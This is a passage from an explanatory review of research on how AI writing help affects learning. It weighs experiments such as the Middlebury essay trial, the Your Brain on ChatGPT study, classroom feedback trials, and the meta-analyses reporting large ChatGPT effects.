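Suppose Owen takes the lesson on the five principles, studies a letter that AI has revised, and then writes to the councillor about the swimming pool. He will probably put the winter closure and the saving at the top and cut the pool's history. He will still have to find out what the heating costs and decide what to say about the retired swimmers. Participants in the cover-letter experiments didn't face problems like these, because the researchers gave them a letter full of content for both the practice and the test. They had to choose what to cut and what to put first, which is part of planning, but they didn't have to work out what they thought. If people who rely on AI get less practice at that, these experiments could not have detected it.

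The tool was also compared with a weak form of practice. Four minutes of rewriting a letter alone taught people nothing measurable, whereas the case for practice rests on evidence such as the accounting students' two years of writing with thorough feedback. In Study 3, where the tool was compared with editors, a stronger alternative, its lead was smaller. A good example helped more than a few minutes of practice, but nobody has shown that it helps more than a term of writing essays.

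Everyone who used the tool had also taken the lesson first. In Study 2, people who skipped practice went from 3.3 on the pretest to 4.4 on the test, and practising with the tool added another 0.6. Some of that 1.1-point rise must have come from having seven minutes instead of two, but the lesson also told everyone what to look for in the AI's version. People who get a draft from ChatGPT at work have usually had no such lesson, and may not notice what makes it better than what they would have written.

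Most participants were graduates, and over 90% were at least somewhat motivated to improve their writing. Within that group, the benefit didn't clearly depend on education, experience with AI or how well people wrote at the start. Each participant practised with the tool only once. A tenth example might teach much less than the first, or people might stop trying once they expect a rewrite. Lira and colleagues leave the effects of repeated practice to future research. They accept that worries about AI as a crutch are justified when it replaces effort without improving the learning experience.

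The only replication so far appears to be the team's own, in Study 4. In the closest independent experiment, *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people write supportive chat messages to an AI playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Each participant had three short conversations. After the first and second, some got comments on their messages from an AI coach, and their later messages improved by 0.98 SD more than those of people who got no feedback. Two short instructional videos produced a gain of 0.55 SD.

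A model scored these messages too, but human readers agreed with its scores more strongly here. Kumar and colleagues estimate that, with an average-sized improvement, a person would prefer the later response about two-thirds of the time. People rarely copied the coach, and only about 1% of the AI-coached group's conversations contained a full phrase it had recommended. Practice without feedback again did very little, and only 3% of that group reliably improved. All of this happened in one session, so the gain may not have lasted.

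The coach only commented, so participants did all the writing themselves. The cover-letter tool did most of the writing, yet people still learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes between how an AI tool is set up and how much of the thinking its users do, and notes that experiments usually control only the set-up. Study 4 came unusually close to controlling both by randomly assigning some people to edit and others only to look. For cover letters, whether people edited made no difference, but it may matter more for essays. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students' gains lasted if they had used AI as a tutor and faded if they had let it write for them.

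## What do students retain when a model writes their essay?

Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, but only some were allowed to use ChatGPT. A week later, they wrote about the topic again without help. In a much better-known study, researchers at the MIT Media Lab recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, then asked them to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. The two studies give a fair idea of what students retain after a model writes their essay, but less evidence about whether they still write as well as before.

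### Thirty-five minutes with or without ChatGPT

The Middlebury students came to computer labs in spring 2025, and the labs that allowed AI were chosen at random. Each student got one of three topics that most of them knew little about: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. They had up to 35 minutes to study it and write about 500 words. Everybody could read a short introduction and search the web. Students in the AI labs also had a ChatGPT account open on the screen, and about 70% of them used it. All the students then answered five questions about their topic without help.

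A week later 205 of them returned, not knowing they would be tested again. They answered ten questions and had 20 minutes to write a second essay, without AI, notes or the internet. The essay was on the same topic as the first but answered a different question. For example, a student who had first assessed the barriers to carbon capture might now have to compare two ways of doing it. Three or four graders with postgraduate degrees marked each essay without knowing who had used AI, and Contractor and Reyes averaged their marks with a language model's.

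Students who could use AI did better in both sessions:

| | Gain on the test | Gain on the essay |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 0.28 SD | 0.34 SD (written with AI) |
| One week later | 0.21 SD | 0.24 SD (written alone) |

Students without AI got 56% of the questions right on the first test and 50% a week later. Access to AI raised those scores by 7 and 4 percentage points. The gains a week later, on both the test and the essay, are less certain. If AI made no difference, gaps that large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time for the test and 8% for the essay, which just misses the 5% cut-off researchers usually use. But these figures cover everyone in the AI labs, including students who didn't use ChatGPT. For those who did, the estimated gains a week later are 0.30 standard deviations on the test and 0.35 on the essay.

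The graders marked five aspects of each essay. In the first essay, access to AI helped most with organisation (0.31 SD) and less with the use of evidence (0.16). A week later the order had reversed, with evidence at 0.35 and organisation at 0.15. The margins of error are wide, but we would expect this if students remembered facts about carbon capture but not the structure ChatGPT had supplied. Students who had had access to AI also still scored 0.27 SD higher on style and clarity. Perhaps they had learned something about writing, but people also write more clearly about a subject they understand.

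The second essay was on the same topic as the first, so a student who remembered more about gene editing would get a better mark even without learning anything about writing. To test whether students had become better writers, the researchers would have needed an essay on a new topic. The experiment also had little chance of detecting any harm from lost practice, because students with access to AI spent about 48% of their time on writing tasks and students without it spent 53%, a difference of less than two minutes.

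Some of the gain on the first test probably came from students breaking the rule against outside help. About 1% of the students without AI later admitted doing so, and the share was nearly 10 percentage points higher in the AI group. Excluding students who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD, but excluding those supervisors caught reduces it only to 0.24 SD. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains about a fifth of the effect. In the second session, a week later, nobody admitted cheating and supervisors caught no one, so this problem doesn't affect that test.

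A bigger difference from ordinary coursework is that everyone had the same 35 minutes and not much else to do. Most students used all of it, with or without AI. At home, a student who gets an essay from ChatGPT in one minute can spend the other 34 on something else. Contractor and Reyes make this point themselves, and don't conclude that students in general will learn more as AI spreads.

Students with AI showed no sign of an illusion of mastery. They rated their own knowledge about the same as students without AI did, although they scored higher. The students without AI overestimated its benefit, guessing that it would have raised their later test score by 25 percentage points, six times the actual gain. Those with AI guessed 3 points.

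### Help with reading and help with writing

To explain these results, Contractor and Reyes set out a small economic model of a student with an essay to write. The student can put effort into research (reading and searching) and into writing. Both add to what the student knows. Writing also produces the essay, which is better if the student knows more. The student cares about both learning and the mark, and works until further effort is no longer worth it.

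As a tutor, AI makes reading more productive, because the student can ask about whatever is confusing. The student learns more from each page and so reads more. But if AI also writes the essay, the student's own work has no effect on the mark. That removes one reason to work, so the student reads and writes less. The tutoring also helps less, because a student who isn't going to write the essay has less reason to follow up an explanation.

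A small example makes the sizes easier to compare. Suppose that every quantity in the model equals 1, as in an illustration that Contractor and Reyes draw, and that tutoring doubles what a unit of reading teaches. The equations then give:

| | Effort on research | Effort on writing | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI explains, student writes | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| AI writes the essay, no tutoring | 1 | 1 | 2 |
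| AI explains and writes the essay | 2 | 1 | 5 |

(The student who delegates still does a little writing, such as taking notes.)

The units are arbitrary. In the last row, a student who gets both kinds of help learns exactly as much as one with no AI. The first student could have learned more than twice as much by asking for explanations and then writing the essay, so comparing the two would hide the harm done by delegation.

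In the theoretical model, students may hand in an AI essay that is worse than the one they would have written, because it saves them time and effort. They are less likely to do this if they value the knowledge. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes gave out lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays, so students had some reason to learn the material whether or not AI wrote their essay. Students have less reason to learn it in a course that marks only the essay.

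In this model, writing adds to the student's knowledge of gene editing but doesn't improve their writing skill. The model can therefore explain why a student who delegates the writing might know less about the topic a week later, but it can't show whether a year of delegating would leave them unable to organise an argument.

### The seven students who delegated

A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by whether the AI had done the work for them, worked with them, or both. One student in the first group pasted in the essay question, asked for at least 500 words, and got a complete essay. The student then sent back a lightly edited version and asked for the word count.

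The results for each group, compared with the students who had no AI, look like this:

| What ChatGPT did | Students | First test | Essay with AI | Test a week later | Essay alone a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the student | 7 | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Explained or commented | 46 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Both | 20 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

(All differences are in standard deviations.)

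The average first essay by students who delegated the writing to AI was better than about 93% of those by students without AI. A week later, that advantage was gone. Students who used ChatGPT for explanations did almost no better than students without AI on the first essay, but did somewhat better on both the test and the essay a week later.

Seven people is a very small sample, though. The delegators' −0.14 is compatible with anything from a full standard deviation worse than the students without AI to about 0.7 better. Their fall from 1.50 is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of it was bound to happen once they had to write without ChatGPT, which had produced the good essay. To tell whether they learned less than other students, we have to compare the groups a week later, and chance could easily explain the gap between −0.14 and 0.23. The explainers' lead over the students without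 AI is also too imprecise to rule out no difference.

It is also hard to tell who delegated. When a language model sorted the same conversations, it found 18 delegators instead of 7. Contractor and Reyes classed 32% of AI users as delegators in a July 2026 version of their paper, but 9% in the October version. The July version also differs in reporting only a small gain on the first essay and a gain of 5 percentage points, rather than 4, on the later test. The delegators' essay advantage disappears in both versions, so the general pattern doesn't depend on one way of sorting people, but I wouldn't trust the exact figures.

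The most serious difficulty is that the students chose how to use ChatGPT. The seven delegators had got 43% of the questions right before they started, compared with 27% for the students who asked for explanations. The delegators also spent 15% less time overall. They may have already known a bit about the topic, not found it very interesting, and been likely to learn little from the session anyway. Contractor and Reyes's own model implies that students who delegate differ from the others before they use AI.

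Twenty students both asked ChatGPT for explanations and had it write some of their text. An AI detector attributed 57% of their first essays to AI, yet a week later they were about as far ahead as those who had mainly asked for explanations. With so few students, this could be luck. It could also mean that having ChatGPT write some of the text does little harm to someone who asks enough questions about it.

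Students can hand over much of their thinking just by asking for explanations. One essay question was which of CRISPR's technical challenges was the most important to address first, and what might overcome it. In a conversation that Contractor and Reyes give as an example of explanation, a student asked ChatGPT what the main challenges were, which was the most important to address first, and which approaches were promising. ChatGPT answered all three questions. Even if the student then wrote the essay without further help, its central judgement was ChatGPT's. The student might well remember the answer a week later, and do well on the test and the second essay, without having practised deciding what to argue.

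### Quoting one's own essay

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues studied 54 people, mostly students, from five universities around Boston. They randomly assigned 18 people to each of three groups. One group used ChatGPT as its only source, one could search the web but not use AI, and one had no tools. In each of three sessions, participants wrote for 20 minutes on a question from the SAT, a US college admissions test, such as whether having too many choices is a problem. They wore electrode caps while they wrote, and afterwards an interviewer asked them to quote a sentence from their essay without looking at it.

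| People who quoted a sentence correctly | ChatGPT | Web search | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Session 2 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Session 3 | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The zero and the 14 below it are both striking. By the second session people knew the question was coming, and most of the ChatGPT group could answer it. They presumably took care to remember a line, which is easy to do even with an essay someone else wrote. So the first result reflects how little attention people had paid to the text, rather than an inability to remember it. The web searchers also had help, but they generally put what they found into their own sentences, and they remembered those about as well as people with no tools, as the generation effect would predict.

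Quoting a sentence is a narrow test of what someone has retained. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, point out that understanding matters more than reciting, and that sentences written by ChatGPT may be more complex and so harder to memorise. The interviewers also asked participants to summarise their main arguments. Those answers would have been a better test, but the study doesn't report them.

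Participants' sense of ownership was less clear-cut than their recall. After the first session, half of the ChatGPT group said that the essay was entirely theirs, and three people said that none of it was. Fewer of the web searchers (six) claimed full ownership, but none of them disowned their essay completely. By the third session, 12 of the ChatGPT group claimed full ownership, compared with 17 of the searchers and all 18 people with no tools. Some ChatGPT users felt guilty, and one said that using it "feels like cheating". Stanković and colleagues suggest that people who claimed less of an essay may have written less of it. If so, they judged their contribution accurately, and it would be more worrying if anyone had pasted in most of an essay and still considered it entirely their own.

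Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the nine who had used ChatGPT wrote alone and the nine who had written alone used ChatGPT. They all chose from topics they had already written about. According to the paper's results section, seven of the nine writing alone could quote a sentence correctly, compared with one of the nine using ChatGPT. That would mean that poor recall accompanied the use of ChatGPT and did not last once people wrote without it. However, the paper's discussion and abstract report better recall in the other group, which is one of the inconsistencies Stanković and colleagues list.

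Recognition of the old topics might be a better measure of what students retained. Only three of the nine former ChatGPT users recognised all three questions they had written about, while everyone who had written alone did. Chance would produce a gap this wide only about 1% of the time. But this result is also unclear, because a later summary in the paper appears to attribute the perfect score to the former ChatGPT users.

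### What the brain recordings can show

Kosmyna and colleagues used the voltage changes that the electrodes picked up on the scalp to calculate connectivity, which is roughly how well activity at one electrode predicts activity at another a moment later. Connectivity was strongest overall in people who wrote without tools, weaker in those who used web search and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. When former ChatGPT users wrote alone in the fourth session, their connectivity was lower than the highest levels the no-tools group had reached. Kosmyna and colleagues call this kind of drawback "cognitive debt", meaning that people save effort now but are worse off for it later.

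Composing an essay is a different task from reading and pasting one, so we should expect brain activity to differ between them. A driver's brain activity presumably differs from a passenger's too, but that wouldn't show that the passenger was forgetting how to drive. Stronger brain connectivity also isn't always better. Kosmyna explains in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025) that it can mean someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed. Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity may reflect a different strategy, shifts of attention or lower motivation.

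The researchers called a connection "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of such connections doesn't measure the absolute strength of a group's connectivity. The groups also didn't rank the same way in every frequency range. In the beta band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group with no tools.

Only the fourth session could reveal a debt, and its result depends on which earlier session it is compared with. The former ChatGPT users had lower connectivity than the no-tools group had in its second and third sessions, after practice at writing unaided in the lab, but higher connectivity than that group had in its first. The first session seems the fairer comparison because the former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, though they were already used to the electrodes and had written on the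 topic before. Nobody repeated a topic with the same tool, so the study can't separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of returning to an old topic.

The nine people who switched from writing alone to using ChatGPT showed higher connectivity than the ChatGPT group had in earlier sessions. The neuroscientist Adam Green told Scientific American that this was the opposite of what one might expect. Kosmyna thinks it could matter how far along students are in their learning when they first get AI. That would fit the idea that people get more out of a model's version of an argument if they have already composed their own. But these people were also trying a new tool and returning to a topic they had written about before, and either could have made them more alert.

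### How the argument over the study has gone

Stanković and colleagues praise the study's question and dataset as important and valuable, but find its conclusions too strong. They calculate that reliable results would have required about 159 participants, though their standard, a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, is demanding. Their objection to the statistical analysis is stronger. The original researchers may have run up to 1,000 separate analyses of electrode pairs, and with that many, some will look significant by chance. The researchers say they corrected for this in places, but don't make clear how or where. One figure also refers to a group that switched from no tools to web search, which wasn't part of the study's design.

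Other researchers have been more welcoming. Steve Graham, who has led several major meta-analyses on writing, told Education Week (2025) that the field needs this kind of study to understand what happens when people use ChatGPT. Guido Makransky, an educational psychologist, found the paper interesting but told Scientific American that students would and should use AI differently in real life. The 20-minute limit may have affected how participants used ChatGPT, since one went back to it for lack of time and felt guilty about doing so.

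The team soon tried to calm the coverage. In a *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot" or "damage", none of which appear in their paper. But the paper did claim to demonstrate "a likely decrease in learning skills". The same passage on the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, now describes exploring "any potential changes in learning skills" and includes a warning to treat the conclusions as preliminary. These statements address the publicity but not the detailed criticisms, which Stanković and colleagues published months later.

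The study still seems to be a preprint, a paper released before other experts have reviewed it for a journal. In 2025 the team expected review to take four months to two years. *PAUSE*, a September 2026 paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, still cites it as a preprint. No independent replication appears to have been published, so the findings on both memory and the brain rest on one small group of people around Boston.

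### Learning less and writing worse

The Middlebury students and the Boston participants could use ChatGPT however they liked. In Boston, three participants used it only for translation, while others pasted in most of their essays. To measure how delegation itself affects what students retain, researchers would have to randomly assign some students to have the model write their essays and others to ask it only for explanations.

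Still, both studies suggest that people keep little of an essay they didn't write. The Boston participants couldn't quote their essays minutes later unless they had prepared for the question, and the Middlebury delegators' large advantage was gone after a week. People did learn from a model's text in the cover-letter experiments, but they only had to notice a few features of its layout and style. The many facts and the chain of reasons in an essay on gene editing are harder to absorb while checking its word count.

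For a biology student that is a loss, since the point of the essay was to learn biology. But there is almost no evidence in either study that students also became worse writers. The Middlebury delegators' unaided essays were close to those of students who had never had AI. In Boston, the former ChatGPT users' unaided essays got high marks from both human teachers and an AI judge, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that ChatGPT users did worse "at all levels", including scoring. Some of these essays contained phrases from the writers' earlier ChatGPT sessions, so they had retained at least a little of the wording.

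But these results come from just sixteen people, who wrote about topics they had seen before, after one to three sessions with ChatGPT. They are weak evidence of what happens to someone who delegates every essay for a year and then has to write about something new.

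## What have classroom trials of AI feedback and editing found over weeks and months?

Classroom trials come a little closer to that situation, because students write several texts over weeks or months and sometimes have to write alone. Most test AI feedback or editing rather than having AI write the text. They suggest that AI help improves the text a student is working on, but it is much less clear whether the student writes the next one better. Meta-analyses of ChatGPT and learning report far larger benefits, partly because of what they counted as learning and which groups they compared.

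### A semester of editing with ChatGPT

In *A Cynical Pilot Study on AI-Assisted University Student Writing Development*, Thomas and Huntley (2026) asked whether students who revise with ChatGPT become better writers. They followed 93 first-year students in two classes of a compulsory English course at a Japanese university. Five times between April and July, the students wrote for 15 minutes in class under a teacher's supervision, on topics such as a hobby or their summer plans. They then revised their drafts using a checklist of questions, such as whether their ideas connected clearly. One class worked through the checklist alone, while the other used it to ask ChatGPT for feedback.

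Thomas and Huntley scored only the first drafts, which students wrote before ChatGPT commented on them. A student who learned from its comments on the hobby essay should have written a better first draft of the next essay. Each draft could earn up to one point for length, varied vocabulary, relevance to the topic and accuracy.

| Average score for first drafts | Self-editing class, task 1 | Self-editing class, task 4 | ChatGPT class, task 1 | ChatGPT class, task 4 |
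|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Varied vocabulary | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Relevance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Total (out of 4) | 2.77 | 2.97 | 2.82 | 2.97 |

By the fourth task the two classes had the same total. The self-editing class had improved very slightly more, but chance could easily explain the difference. Thomas and Huntley conclude that ChatGPT polished the students' final drafts without developing their skill. They describe the drafts as relatively free of errors but didn't score them.

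By the fourth task, the ChatGPT class was writing more accurately, with about 10 errors per 100 words compared with 14 in the self-editing class. Its students may have learned from ChatGPT's corrections, but reading in English for 45 minutes just before writing may also have helped them. The other class read after writing. On the fifth task, however, the ChatGPT class made slightly more errors (20 per 100 words against 18). Thomas and Huntley left that task out of their main analysis because they thought its topic was harder.

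The scale is a bigger problem. The rise in relevance accounts for all of the improvement in both classes. Phrases such as "Hello" and "Thank you for reading" counted as irrelevant, and the first task was a self-introduction, so much of the improvement may come from students no longer greeting the reader. The scores would hardly show whether either class learned to organise an essay or support a claim. The classes were also so small that the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.6 SD, which is larger than the gain from AI practice in the cover-letter experiments.

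Each method was tried with only one class, and the students revised at home. Some self-editors may have used AI anyway, and some of the ChatGPT class may have asked for a corrected version instead of feedback, since nobody had taught them how to learn from it. The ChatGPT class also handed in more plagiarised work, both in other assignments and among the drafts they were supposed to write alone. (Thomas and Huntley removed those drafts from the data.) The extra plagiarism could just be a difference between two classes, or students who were allowed to revise with AI may have started using it to write.

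### Other trials and longer records

*Beyond grammar* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from an eight-week trial in East China with 53 undergraduates learning Chinese as a second language. One group got feedback from ChatGPT while they wrote, and the other relied on their teacher's usual support. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the final writing test and gained more confidence, including in coming up with ideas. But this may simply be because they got more feedback, since a teacher with a full class can't comment on every paragraph as it's written. If so, a second teacher might have helped just as much.

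*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) summarises two randomised trials at universities. Among 150 Chinese students, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that those who used ChatGPT got higher writing scores than a control group and students who used an older automated marking tool. But the ChatGPT group's image of the second-language writers they hoped to become had weakened. Zhang (2025) found, among 259 students, that AI feedback helped most with organisation. The scores are evidence of learning only if students wrote their final texts without AI, and Inoshita and colleagues don't say whether they did in either trial.

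Most of these students were writing in a foreign language, where much of the difficulty is grammar and vocabulary. The results may not apply to someone like Owen, whose sentences are fine but who can't decide what to say about the swimming pool.

Comparing students' work from before and after ChatGPT's release may be quicker than running a trial, but it can't by itself isolate AI's effect on skill. KQED reports on data scientists who obtained all the comments that students at a large public university had posted on online discussion boards before and after the release. These comments can show that students' posts changed, but not that their skill did, because ChatGPT may have written some of the later ones. Supervised national exams would avoid this problem, but a fall in scores after 2022 could be due to school closures during the pandemic or a change in the exam.

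### Comments on a student's own draft

Suppose Owen drafts his essay alone, then gets AI feedback that he hasn't said what will happen to the retired people who swim in winter. He adds two sentences and the essay improves. But he has learned something about writing only if, when he later argues about school lunches, he thinks to ask who would lose out.

Jennifer Meyer tested AI feedback with German high school students writing in English. According to The Hechinger Report, about 200 students, chosen at random, got AI feedback on their first drafts, while another 250 revised without it. The students with feedback wrote better revisions and felt more motivated to rewrite. When everyone then wrote an essay on a different topic, the students who had received feedback did no better than the others.

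That result came after a single round of feedback from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Nobody would expect one set of comments from a teacher to transform a pupil's writing either, and Meyer doesn't know how many rounds it would take. Students might also lose interest once the novelty wore off. Meyer had told the model to leave out praise and go straight to criticism, because an earlier study had found that when teachers began with praise, pupils thought their work was already good enough. This seemed to work, though some teachers wanted the praise put back.

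There is some evidence that gains from automated feedback fade. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies from secondary schools and universities, covers both older software and newer tools built on language models. On average, automated feedback improved writing by 0.36 SD. For surface features such as grammar and spelling, the advantage was 0.31 SD on tests right after the feedback ended, but it had disappeared (−0.02) on later tests. A student may accept a correction to "informations" many times and still make the error when writing without feedback.

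Comparisons between AI and teachers are harder to interpret than they look, because good feedback isn't always effective. Steiss and colleagues (2024), whose study Inoshita and colleagues also summarise, compared comments on 200 secondary school essays and found that trained people gave better feedback than ChatGPT on four of five criteria. But pupils may not read even excellent comments, or may have stopped caring about the essay by the time the comments arrive.

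Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback*, pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students and found no statistically significant difference in performance between those who got feedback from AI and those who got it from people. The estimated difference was 0.25 SD, with a plausible range from −0.11 to 0.60, so there could still be a difference large enough to matter to a school.

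None of these trials compares comments on a student's own draft with a draft the model supplies. Comments plausibly teach more, because they address the student's own mistakes, which a supplied draft may not do. The student also has to write something before getting comments. But ready-made revisions worked well in the cover-letter experiments.

### When AI comes in, and how much of it

Meyer thinks students would generally learn more if they wrote a first draft before turning to AI, and worries about giving these tools to very weak writers and to young children who haven't learned the basics. Many teachers share this intuition. People sometimes cite Kosmyna and colleagues' tool-swap session to support it, but that session is weak evidence.

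When students use AI in the writing process seems to affect how they feel about their writing. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) compares confidence in writing ability among undergraduates who got AI help with ideas, sentences or everything. Students who got help with ideas were confident and became more so over time. Those who got help with sentences steadily lost confidence, perhaps because they kept seeing their own wording replaced. Students who got help with everything stayed confident but showed signs of feeling less ownership of their work.

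Teachers should be careful about taking this as advice. Students can gain confidence without becoming better writers, and those with full support may have been confident mainly because the AI was there. Help with ideas also takes over some of the planning, the part of writing Owen most needs to practise.

The introductory computing course described in *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* tried a draft-first rule on a large scale. In 2024 and 2025 students could use AI for their two short ethics essays however they liked, provided they disclosed it. In 2026 they had to follow these steps:

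1. Write a complete draft alone, with at least two groups affected by the issue and at least one counterargument.
2. Ask an AI tool to refine the draft, but not to rewrite it.
3. Accept suggestions that make the essay clearer and reject any that change its argument.
4. Make final edits, then submit both versions with a short reflection and a disclosure form.

A student who left out the draft or the form got zero. Over 80% of AI users said they had rejected or changed some of the AI's suggestions, most often to protect their own ideas. "My opinion is much better than AI's," one wrote. Students had an incentive to tell their markers this, but the markers saw signs of critical thinking about the AI's suggestions in about four-fifths of the essays.

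For 2025 and 2026, the researchers also tested whether AI use predicted the mark for the second essay, using a model of this form:

second mark = *a* + *b* × first mark + *c* × AI use

AI use is 1 for students who used AI on the second essay and 0 for those who didn't, so *c* is the difference between the two groups' marks on that essay after adjusting for their first mark. It was 0.05 points on a 7-point scale in 2025 and 0.35 points on a 16-point scale in 2026. Either difference could easily be due to chance. In both years, students' first mark predicted their second much better than AI use did.

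The study doesn't show that AI made no difference to the students' writing. AI users had AI help with the second essay, so their marks measure how well they wrote with that help, not what they had learned. Many had also used AI on the first essay, so the statistical model doesn't really control for how well they wrote alone. In 2026 only about two dozen students avoided AI, and marks were so high (nearly 15 out of 16 on average) that there was little room for improvement. The researchers say the result rules out a large effect of AI use, but not a smaller one.

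Students in the 2026 course had to submit a draft of each of their two essays, written before they used AI, but these drafts carried no marks. Scoring them would have shown whether students' own drafts improved from the first essay to the second, though without a comparison group it would still have been hard to say why. Some students may also have secretly had help with the drafts.

Another way to protect students' own work is to limit their use of AI. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned 24 college students to write a short essay with no AI, limited AI or unlimited AI. The limited group could send three prompts and got general guidance in replies of up to 100 words. Writing centre consultants found no clear difference in quality among the three sets of essays.

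Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. With groups this small, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about three times in ten. The limited group's chatbot was also instructed to encourage students to develop their own ideas, so even a reliable difference might have come from the kind of help rather than the limit. The pilot did not test what the students could write alone afterwards. Six of the eight students with unlimited access started writing before they asked for help, which is mildly reassuring.

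### Better models and weaker writers

As models improve, it becomes harder to tell from an essay how much help a student needs. *The Crutch or the Ceiling* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared the work of 90 secondary school students learning English in Hong Kong. In 2022, 44 of them wrote stories with early models such as GPT-2, which usually produced one or a few sentences at a time. The other 46 wrote feature articles with newer models, including GPT-4, that could produce a whole article. Two people marked each text out of 15 for content, language and organisation.

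The best texts written with early and newer models got similar marks, but in the lower-ranked groups, texts written with newer models often scored nearly twice as high. Content improved most and language least. This may be because weaker writers had struggled to connect the isolated sentences that early models gave them, but could copy whole coherent passages from newer ones.

Susanto and colleagues conclude that newer models may mask weak writing ability. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it, because no students wrote without AI. Their "low performers" are students whose AI-assisted texts got low marks, so a weak writer who used GPT-4 well could rank near the top. The two groups of students also did different tasks, and stories may be harder for learners than feature articles. Susanto and colleagues also report that data collection ended in June 2023, but they list Claude 3.5, which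 came out a year later, among the models students could use.

Students colour-coded the parts of their texts that AI had written, and texts with more AI writing tended to get lower marks. This counts against the idea that students can get a good mark simply by copying. Weaker writers may have relied on AI more, or the pasted passages may have fitted together badly. Teachers could at least find out which students can write alone by occasionally setting a short supervised task.

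### Why meta-analyses report such large gains

Anyone who looks up ChatGPT and learning will probably find much larger effects, usually reported as *g*, a version of *d* with a small correction for sample size. *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* reports an average of 0.57 from 21 studies. Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT enhance learning?*, found 0.70 from 62 studies. Wang and Fan (2025) found 0.87 for learning performance from 51 studies, and *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise* reports 1.19 from 52. Yeo and Lansford (2025), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning*, covered all kinds of AI in 228 studies and found a correlation of 0.53 with cognitive outcomes, equivalent to a *d* of about 1.25.

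An effect of 0.87 would put the average student with ChatGPT above about 81% of students without it. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Color Me Confounded* that it would also make a general-purpose chatbot more effective than tutoring software designed only for teaching.

Lawson and colleagues re-examined the studies behind the meta-analyses by Deng and by Wang and Fan. Many of those studies concern other subjects, but the faults they found matter just as much for writing. The most basic is that some studies let students use ChatGPT in the final test, which happened in 7 of the 48 comparisons in Deng's set that tested students directly and in 8 of the 36 in Wang and Fan's. In one, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand. Such a comparison doesn't show that the ChatGPT group learned more, just as Owen's 81 against a classmate's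 58 doesn't show that Owen has become a better writer.

Unequal teaching was more common. In 19 of the 63 comparisons in Deng's set, the two groups were clearly taught differently, and in 18 of those the difference favoured the ChatGPT group. Typically, that group got feedback or help with problems and the control group got little or none. Such a study may show that feedback helps, but it can't show that ChatGPT gives better feedback than a person would. In another 33 comparisons, the teaching was described too vaguely for Lawson and colleagues to tell whether it was equal.

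They then looked for fair tests of learning, in which both groups had similar teaching, equal practice at whatever the test required and the same amount of time. Of the 41 comparisons in Deng's set that tested learning without ChatGPT, only two clearly met all three conditions. ChatGPT users did better in one and worse in the other. The average of 0.70 therefore comes largely from comparisons whose fairness readers can't check. Many of those studies may have been fair but badly described, so the shortage of clearly fair tests doesn't show that ChatGPT has no benefit.

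Some of the studies are more careful. Xiao (2024) compared a ten-week writing course that used ChatGPT with a traditional one, gave both groups the same materials and writing tasks, and tested them with a standardised argumentative essay. Christenson and colleagues list it among a few studies that found modest improvements in students' independent learning and English writing when AI tools accompanied instruction, which suggests an effect well below 0.87.

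Small studies and tests devised by researchers also push the averages up. In *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes*, the average effect was 1.22 in small samples and 0.55 in large ones, and 0.98 on researchers' own tests and 0.56 on standardised tests. A researcher's own test may closely match what the ChatGPT group practised. Small studies produce more extreme results by chance, and those with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, add that many of the outcomes have no clear link to lasting learning. A test at the end of a short trial can't show what students will be able to do next term. Weidlich and colleagues think the published averages could understate ChatGPT's benefits as well as overstate them.

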